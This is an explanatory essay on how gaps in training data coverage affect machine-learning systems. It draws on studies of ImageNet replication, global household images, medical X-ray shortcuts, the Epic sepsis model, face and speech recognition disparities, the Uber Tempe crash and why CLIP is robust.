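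Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the models kept almost the same order, and these formulas described the relation well:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

Each extra point on the old test went with more than one extra point on the new one. On ImageNet, the network AlexNet scored 56.5% on the old pictures and 44.0% on the new ones, while the best model in the study scored 82.9% and 72.2%. The best model therefore led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new one.

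This is strong evidence against severe overfitting to the test. Later models came after more years of tuning, so overfitting should have made them lose the most on new pictures, but they lost the least. Chance can't explain the general drop either, because with 10,000 pictures it would account for only about one point. Recht and colleagues think the most likely cause is some difference between the old and new pictures, although they can't rule out that tuning lowered every model's new score by about the same amount.

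A further experiment showed how much small choices in collecting pictures can matter. The workers had seen grids of pictures and selected those that showed a given object. The team made three ImageNet test sets, which differed in how often workers had selected the pictures:

| Average share of workers who selected a picture | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
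| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of Flickr photographs, but the models' average accuracy varied by 14 points across them. That is about the gap between the best and worst networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few models designed to match it. Workers had selected the original test pictures 71% of the time, very close to the rate for the hardest new set, so selection rate alone doesn't explain why that set was harder than the original. In a small check on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones.

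Between AlexNet and the best model, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5 on the old test, from 43.5% to 17.1%, and by a factor of 2.0 on the new one, from 56.0% to 27.8%. In a population split evenly between the two tests' pictures, the harder new pictures' share of all errors would have risen from 56% to 62%. Errors therefore became slightly more concentrated on the harder pictures, but almost all of the improvement carried over to them.

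The new test is still a poor measure of ImageNet's coverage gaps, because the team deliberately took its pictures from the same source as the originals. If Flickr users in the late 2000s rarely photographed a certain kind of kitchen, both tests will have few pictures of it.

### Household objects around the world

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, tested models on pictures that come from quite different places. They used two collections of everyday objects:

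- *DollarStreet* has about 38,000 pictures in 96 categories from homes in 54 countries. Its makers chose households with a wide range of incomes.
- *GeoDE* has about 61,000 pictures in 40 categories. Internet users in 19 countries contributed them.

The team tested 98 vision models, from small networks trained on ImageNet to versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions on the web. Some of the CLIP models learned from 2 billion pictures. For comparison, the team also used ImageNet-V2, the test set that Recht and colleagues built, and standard tests of how well ImageNet models handle new kinds of picture.

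The table shows how much accuracy rose across the models, and how many points a model tended to gain for each extra point on ImageNet. The last column gives R², which is 1 if a straight line fits the relation perfectly and 0 if it doesn't fit at all.

| Test | Type of picture | Total gain in points | Gain per ImageNet point | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New Flickr photographs | 37.7 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
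| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 63.0 | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | Drawings and other artistic versions | 73.4 | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual settings and positions | 51.8 | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| DollarStreet | Household objects worldwide | 18.9 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 62.75 points on the sketches, renditions and ObjectNet, but by 33.5 points on GeoDE and only 18.9 on DollarStreet. A research group that followed only the standard tests would have greatly overestimated how much models had improved at recognising objects in people's homes.

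Accuracy on DollarStreet also improved unevenly, as the fourth step of the argument requires. It rose in every region, but almost twice as fast for pictures from Europe as for pictures from Africa. The gap between the two regions more than tripled, from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the strongest.

The tripling of the gap between regions is less dramatic than it sounds, because most of the increase is between very weak models and ordinary ones. A model that recognises almost nothing can't have a large gap, so the gap was bound to start small. ResNets, a family of ordinary and fairly old networks, already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model.

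On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates in the different regions, and better scores on standard tests did not predict a larger or smaller gap between them. The average gap was 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model. Progress on the standard tests did not close the gap in either collection, but only the DollarStreet results suggest that it grew.

Income may partly explain the difference, since GeoDE's contributors all had internet access while DollarStreet includes very poor homes. Richards and colleagues tested one CLIP model on homes within the same income band. In the two bands they report, Europe was still ahead of Africa by about 7 and 9 points. Those gaps are smaller than the typical gap across DollarStreet, which suggests that income accounts for only part of the overall gap.

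The category names are another weakness. A model trained on ImageNet can answer only with ImageNet's 1,000 category names, so the researchers had to match each DollarStreet category to one of them. "Everyday shoes" became "running shoe", "home" became "manufactured home" and "medication" became "medicine cabinet". A model that correctly recognises a pair of sandals is therefore marked wrong. This must lower the scores on DollarStreet, and it may lower them more in places where everyday shoes are less often running shoes. Retraining only the final layer of one model on DollarStreet pictures more than tripled its accuracy there, so mismatched names may have caused some of the original errors. The problem is smaller with GeoDE, where one category can match up to 25 ImageNet categories. But many of the CLIP models used DollarStreet's own category names and still had large gaps between regions.

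Two more checks support the idea that missing training data cause at least part of the gap. Richards and colleagues made a rough estimate that LAION, a web collection used to train many CLIP models, contains 2.24 times as many pictures from Europe as from Africa, based on how closely its pictures resemble those in DollarStreet. They also fine-tuned a model on DollarStreet pictures several times, raising the share from Europe and the Americas from 50% to 100% while keeping the number of pictures constant, and the gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of 98 models, because the researchers changed the coverage themselves and kept other things equal.

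Common methods for making models more robust did little to reduce the gap. The team tried five of them on a ResNet-50. Only AugMix, which trains the model on mixtures of distorted pictures, reduced the gap on both collections, by 1.9 points on GeoDE and 0.9 on DollarStreet. The other four reduced it on one collection and increased it on the other. Larger models and larger training sets didn't reduce it either, although the results were too uncertain to show whether scale made it worse. DINOv2, a medium-sized model trained on an automatically curated collection, had the smallest gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points, but still had a large one on DollarStreet.

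Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues had reported the same main results a year earlier in a preprint with a bolder title, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023). The conference version replaced "real-world generalization" with "crowdsourced, global data", which describes more accurately what the team measured. It also added the checks on income and on the share of Western pictures, and changed a heading from "Explaining" the widening gap to "Exploring" it.

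The preprint says that standard generalisation tests improved up to 2.5 times as fast as the geographic ones. The later abstract gives that ratio for ImageNet itself, which is less accurate, because the table implies ratios of about 1.9 for ImageNet (1 / 0.53) and 2.7 for the average of the generalisation tests. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures may not describe the models in use now.

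### When gains carry over

Recht's and Richards's teams both found that models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other pictures too. Even on DollarStreet, scores rose with ImageNet scores in nearly a straight line, but the slope was shallower. An extra point on ImageNet came with 1.18 points on ImageNet-V2 but only 0.53 on DollarStreet.

Other researchers have found similar lines. Richards and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues, *Accuracy on the Line*, which reports a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy after a distribution shift. Recht and colleagues mention a related study by Kornblith and others, in which models that did better on ImageNet usually also did better on other image datasets after retraining on them.

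Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how such a line could arise. Every picture has a difficulty and every model has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

chance of a right answer = Φ(skill − difficulty)

Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which gives 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. Suppose that every picture has a difficulty of 0 in an old test and 0.5 in a new one. A model with a skill of 1 gets 84% on the old test and 69% on the new one, while a model with a skill of 2 gets 98% and 93%. The better model leads by 14 points on the old test and 24 on the new one. Harder pictures alone can therefore lower every model's score, leave the order unchanged and produce a slope above 1, as in the repetition of ImageNet.

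In the model, when difficulty varies within each test, the relation becomes an exact straight line if one plots Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the skill margin that would give each accuracy, instead of accuracy itself. The team found that this scale also fitted the real results better. They stress that the model is only an illustration and may not be the true explanation.

Its main assumption is that a single skill determines accuracy on both tests. A coverage gap can break that assumption. Suppose that training on more Western pictures raises a model's skill on Western kitchens from 1 to 2, but on other kitchens only from 1 to 1.25. If the other kitchens have a difficulty of 0.5, accuracy on them rises 8 points, from 69% to 77%, compared with 14 points for Western kitchens of difficulty 0. If many models improve this way, their scores can still fall along a line, but with a shallow slope.

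But a shallow slope doesn't prove that this is what happened on DollarStreet. A test with some very easy pictures and some nearly impossible ones would also have a shallow slope in the single-skill model, and the poor match between category names could make many pictures nearly impossible. The experiment that varied the share of Western pictures is more convincing evidence than the slope.

A trend line across many models is also a poor guide for choosing between two with nearly the same score. The ImageNet models in the repetition ranged from 21% to 83% on the old test, so nearly any sensible measure of image recognition would have put them in roughly the same order. But among the fifty copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained, the ordinary score was little help in finding the copies that handled pixelated pictures best.

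The relation can even reverse, because a change that helps with unfamiliar inputs can lower the usual score. This happened when Madan and colleagues used more varied training data, and when SUBG fixed both shortcuts in UrbanCars. Richards and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Teney and others that reports such reversals on real-world datasets, and a 2023 paper by Fang and others in which gains on ImageNet did not carry over to pictures from outside the web.

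Gains in test scores seem most likely to carry over to new inputs when those inputs come from a similar source and the models differ widely in general ability. They are least reliable when the models score almost the same, or when one model gets its advantage from a clue that works only in the original dataset. A developer can check whether gains carry over by plotting many models' scores on the original and new inputs, but this requires labelled examples from the gap, so it can't be done for a gap nobody has noticed.

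## Failures in medicine, face and speech recognition, and driving

Developers often discover a gap in their data only when their system is used on data from a new source, such as another hospital or a different group of speakers. In each case below, the developers had failed to collect or plan for something common. Missing data explain some of these failures much better than others, because a badly chosen label, a design decision or careless use can cause the same mistakes.

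### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

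The *AUC* measures performance as the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training data. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined score can be higher than both because it also includes comparisons between patients at different hospitals, which no doctor at either hospital needs. If the test X-rays had the same pneumonia rates as the full collections, about 73% of all comparisons would be between an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. A model can get all of these right by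 giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient. When Zech and colleagues ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.861.

As in Compton and colleagues' experiments, a network could recognise the hospital from the X-ray alone. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Technicians place a small metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and its style differs between hospitals, but the network didn't need the marker. When the team divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

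To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
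| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on the usual test, but it did no better on the X-rays from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the way the researchers combined the data inflated the scores. The evidence that performance in Indiana fell is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

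Pooling the full collections may even have helped in Indiana. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 there, compared with 0.756 for one trained only on Mount Sinai and 0.725 for one trained only on NIH, although with 39 cases these differences could be due to chance. Compton and colleagues found that adding a second hospital's data can harm a model's performance on its worst group, but here the clearest harm was that the test score became less reliable.

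Pneumonia rates differed partly because different kinds of patients got X-rays. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also contributed to the difference by counting pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

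Developing and testing a model within one hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. The two departments used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model could use the type of X-ray machine as a clue to the disease.

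The study simulated a screening programme, so its errors harmed no patients. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network trained on both hospitals wrongly flagged 29% of healthy patients in the combined test but 77% in Indiana. A hospital in Indiana that bought the system because of the combined test would have had to deal with far more false alarms than it expected.

### COVID-19 X-rays from two separate sources

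Early in the pandemic, many researchers built models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Few X-rays of infected patients were publicly available, so several teams took them from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind. Its 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients were mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers. For uninfected patients, it used 112,120 X-rays that NIH had taken by 2015, before COVID-19 existed.

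In the dataset, all patients from the first source were infected, and all patients from the second were uninfected. Every difference between the sources therefore perfectly predicted infection, including how people cropped the pictures and which machines took them. In Zech's data, the hospital was a strong but imperfect predictor of disease because each hospital had both ill and healthy patients.

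Models trained on this dataset did very well on held-out X-rays from it, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues expected models trained on the Spanish X-rays to do better, because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region, but those models also did well on their own test set and poorly on the other dataset. In the Spanish data, the uninfected patients all came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the infected ones came from several hospitals.

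The team then tested simpler models, which had the same problem, so the network's size was not the cause. The Spanish X-rays might also have been harder to classify because their labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the team counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease, according to a radiologist.

The researchers also swapped the left-right markers between two X-rays, one from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient. The swap multiplied the model's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 by about a million and divided the odds for the infected patient by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had a larger effect in only 4 of 1,000 trials for the uninfected patient and in none for the infected one. The exact size of the effect means little because it comes from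 a single pair, but it shows that a marker with no medical meaning can change the model's answer.

The models may also have learned something about the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to make uninfected patients' X-rays look like infected ones, it clouded the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the picture. They also warn that some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. For example, infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in both datasets. A good score at a new hospital is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

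This failure clearly comes from how researchers assembled the data, and choosing better sources seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for shortcuts in the sharpness and contrast of X-rays. It found both kinds in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

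The documented harm is mainly wasted research at a time when hospitals needed help. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of X-ray and scan models fit for clinical use, and shortcuts were a major reason.

### A sepsis alarm with several possible faults

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of widely used patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

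*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Those figures imply that only about 12% of the alerts concerned a patient who had sepsis.

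Doctors also look for sepsis themselves, so a patient the model missed could still be treated. More tellingly, the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. In return, doctors and nurses had to deal with false alarms. Patients may also have been harmed if staff relied on the model or learned to ignore it, but the study didn't measure deaths or other harm.

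A coverage gap is only one of several possible causes of these failures. A model developed at some hospitals may not work well for another hospital's patients, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that a sepsis model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by relying on these orders even though its warnings then come too late to be useful. This shortcut could arise even if the training data covered every hospital in the country.

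The definition of sepsis is a third possibility. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found that a different hospital system's sepsis model performed substantially better or worse depending on the definition. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the Michigan study.

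Epic released a new version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. The new version did better than the old one at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its method when it introduced local fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the improvement which fault had mattered most.

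| Health system | AUC of new version | Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 38.9% | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 44.2% | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 71.5% | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 60.3% | 20% | 20.0% |

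The share of flagged visits with sepsis was calculated with each hospital's threshold set to catch 60% of cases. That threshold ranged from a risk score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The new version did worst at the two health systems that treat the most complex patients, where fewer sepsis cases began in the emergency department. The researchers think it detects sepsis more easily in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it in hospital. Sepsis that develops in hospital is harder to predict in general, so more data on it might not remove the difference. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group.

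The last column of the table shows a gap that Epic has disclosed to hospitals. During a patient's first hour, the new version's scores are unreliable without a blood count result, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, they made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases. Because Epic disclosed the gap, it is not a blind spot, but the AUC of 0.82 does not cover these patients.

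The test itself may have a blind spot. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so it couldn't include the patients an alarm could help most, those whose sepsis went unrecognised and untreated.

By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

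### Faces: an audit and its sequel

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first checked two existing face benchmarks and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

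They therefore built a more balanced test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These were easy pictures, with people facing the camera in fairly even light. The table shows how often each program was wrong.

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
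| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. The older benchmarks would have largely hidden this. Microsoft's overall error rate on the parliamentarians was 6.3%, but it would have been about 2.2% if the mix of people had matched IJB-A's and each group's error rate had stayed the same.

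Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern of errors when they looked only at the South African photographs, which were sharp and consistent and showed people with a wide range of skin colours. They checked these separately because the photographs from African parliaments tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the errors. Every one of Microsoft's errors on the South African photographs was on a darker-skinned woman.

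The evidence that missing training data caused the errors is indirect, because the companies didn't say what data they had used. Suresh and Guttag think the likely cause was a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data, and they blame the benchmarks for failing to reveal it. But skin colour can't be the whole explanation, since Face++ was almost perfect on darker-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman, that are more common among darker-skinned people.

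In August 2018, about six months after the first audit appeared, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the three companies it had named and added two others, Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error on everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
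| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

This is close to a direct test of whether gaps close only when someone points them out. All three named companies greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, while the two unnamed companies had error rates in 2018 much like those of the named companies a year earlier. The technical problem proved fairly easy to solve, and the speed of the change suggests that the gap had persisted because the companies had not looked for it or had not cared enough.

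However, the named companies were not a random sample, and there were only five companies. Amazon and Kairos have no results from 2017, so there is no way to tell whether they had improved. The second audit also used the same photographs, which the companies could study by then, so it can't show how far the improvement extended to ordinary pictures of darker-skinned women.

Microsoft's account partly supports the data explanation. In June 2018 the company announced that it had expanded its training data and collected new pictures with attention to skin tone, gender and age. It had also improved the classifier itself, so the better results weren't necessarily due to the data alone.

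### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use a different kind of program, which judges whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 such algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people for a December 2019 report by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka. The most serious differences between demographic groups were in *false positives*, where an algorithm matches photographs of two different people. For many algorithms, false positives were between 10 and 100 times as common in some groups as in others. In good-quality photographs from visa and similar applications, they were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe.

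Many algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, while most others had high ones, which suggests that training data may be a cause. However, NIST didn't investigate causes and didn't have the developers' training data. Some of the most accurate algorithms also showed almost no differences between groups when searching a large collection for one person. These results describe the algorithms of 2019, and vendors have replaced most of them since.

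When police treat a false face recognition match as reliable, they can arrest an innocent person. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A program had matched a poor-quality still from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. In February 2023, as Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff on suspicion of carjacking after another false match. She was eight months pregnant. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, and prosecutors dropped both cases.

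Neither arrest can be traced to a gap in training data. A poor image can produce a false match for anyone, and police made the errors worse. In both cases they put the matched photograph in a line-up, and a witness picked it out. The witness's choice was not independent confirmation, because the program had selected the photograph for its resemblance to the suspect. The witness in the Williams case had seen only the video of the theft. A 2024 settlement with Williams did not change the program, but it bars Detroit's police from arresting someone solely on the basis of a face recognition match or a line-up that follows directly from one.

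### Speech recognition

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognition systems in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). The systems came from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The recordings were interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, and the team compared extracts matched for the speaker's age and gender and for length. They scored each transcript by its *word error rate*:

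word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and all five systems did worse on Black speakers. These averages understate the practical difference, because a transcript is close to useless at a word error rate of 0.5 or more. More than a fifth of the extracts from Black speakers had rates that high, compared with fewer than 2% of those from white speakers.

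A speech recogniser identifies sounds and judges which words are likely to follow one another. To find out which part was failing, the team compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had worded identically. The systems still made about twice as many errors on the Black speakers, so the main problem was how they handled pronunciation and rhythm. Errors also rose with the number of features of African American English in a person's speech. The team concluded that the systems had probably learned from too few recordings of Black speakers.

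That conclusion is plausible but unconfirmed, since the companies did not publish their training data. In addition, the white speakers all lived in California, while the Black speakers lived in North Carolina, Washington, D.C., and New York State. Regional accents and differences in recording may account for some of the gap. The errors harm people who depend on dictation or automatic captions, but the study did not measure those consequences.

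Newer training methods did not remove the difference in a later test. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) examined four models that first learn from large amounts of untranscribed speech. All four did worse on African American English than on mainstream American English. These were research models, so the result doesn't show how the companies' products now perform.

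### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019.

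The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, when there was plenty of time to stop. But the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It changed its classification several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

The NTSB found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg was. The software's classification of an object determined where it expected the object to go. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept discarding the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It often treated her as standing still, or as travelling along the next lane.

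1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid her.

The NTSB traced the failure to decisions by engineers, not to a shortage of training examples. It was a coverage gap in a loose sense, because people often cross roads away from crosswalks and the system was not prepared for that. More pictures of people crossing the road might have helped the software classify Herzberg, but they wouldn't have changed the one-second delay or the rule that discarded her earlier positions.

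The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and did not consider the software the main cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests. Herzberg died, and prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

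### Which gaps people could have foreseen

Several of these gaps were visible before anyone trained or tested a model. The list of sources for the rebuilt COVID-19 dataset showed that all the uninfected patients came from different sources than the infected ones. Counting the faces in a benchmark is slow but takes no special knowledge. Anyone who has driven in a city knows that people cross the road outside crosswalks.

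Other gaps would have been very hard to predict. Zech and colleagues had no obvious reason to suspect that one department's machines stored images in reversed colours, and even without that difference, a network could recognise the hospital from most parts of an X-ray. The Epic model is an intermediate case. An outsider could hardly have guessed how badly it would perform at Michigan, but a hospital could have found out by testing it on its own patients before switching on the alerts.

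Published evidence of accuracy gaps was not enough to make companies close them. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study by Klare and others, which found that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. They also cite a 2015 NIST report in which programs that classify gender did worse on women. Companies were still selling programs with large gaps in 2017. After a public audit named three of them, those three improved their programs within about a year. Publicity and the fear of losing customers may have mattered more than the findings.

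The worst harm came when a system acted, or people acted on its output, before anyone had checked it on the relevant cases. Researchers found the faults in the X-ray models by testing them, and no patient is known to have been injured. In Tempe, the software's treatment of people outside crosswalks came to light when someone was killed. Williams and Woodruff learned about their false matches when police arrested them.

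These cases can't show how often coverage gaps cause harm, because they are a biased sample too. They became known because a researcher had outside data, a journalist investigated, or a government agency had the power to demand a company's records. A hospital that never checks its alarm against patients' later diagnoses will not produce a case like Michigan's, however many patients the alarm misses.

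## Whether broad training removes the gaps

Most of the models in those cases learned from one dataset or a handful. The largest image and language models now learn from much of the public web, which covers a far wider range of situations than anyone would collect for a single purpose. This could close gaps in two ways. First, many situations that a smaller dataset would miss appear on the web at least occasionally. Second, a model can combine things it learned separately, as Madan and colleagues' networks did when they recognised a car from an angle at which they had never seen it. If these effects are strong enough, the fourth step of the argument fails, because improvement reaches parts of the population that nobody targeted.

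### What made CLIP robust

The best-studied example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the new test set that Recht and colleagues built, but CLIP models lose only about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

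Models with higher ordinary scores usually also do better on unfamiliar pictures, so the researchers used a measure that allows for this, called *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = accuracy on the unfamiliar test − accuracy expected there from an ImageNet model with the same ordinary score

Suppose a CLIP model and an ImageNet model both score 75% on ordinary pictures, but on the new ones the CLIP model scores 69% and the ImageNet model 63%. The CLIP model's effective robustness is the 6-point difference between those last two scores.

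CLIP differed from earlier models in the number and kind of training pictures, the use of captions, the phrases that describe each category during testing, and the training method, which rewards the model for matching each picture to its own caption. Fang and colleagues examined these differences one at a time. To test the captions, they found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on the pictures with these captions and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Both networks followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

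The phrases didn't explain CLIP's robustness either, even across more than a hundred variations. CLIP's training method gave little or no robustness when the pictures came only from ImageNet. Earlier studies had already ruled out the number of pictures, because a larger random sample from the same source raises accuracy but not effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues then tested the remaining explanation, the kind of pictures CLIP learns from. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, to train a network with almost no language. The network learned first from the pictures alone, then from category names that a simple text search had found in the captions of 1.7 million of them. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unfamiliar tests, while a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar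 effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because its training pictures are more diverse.

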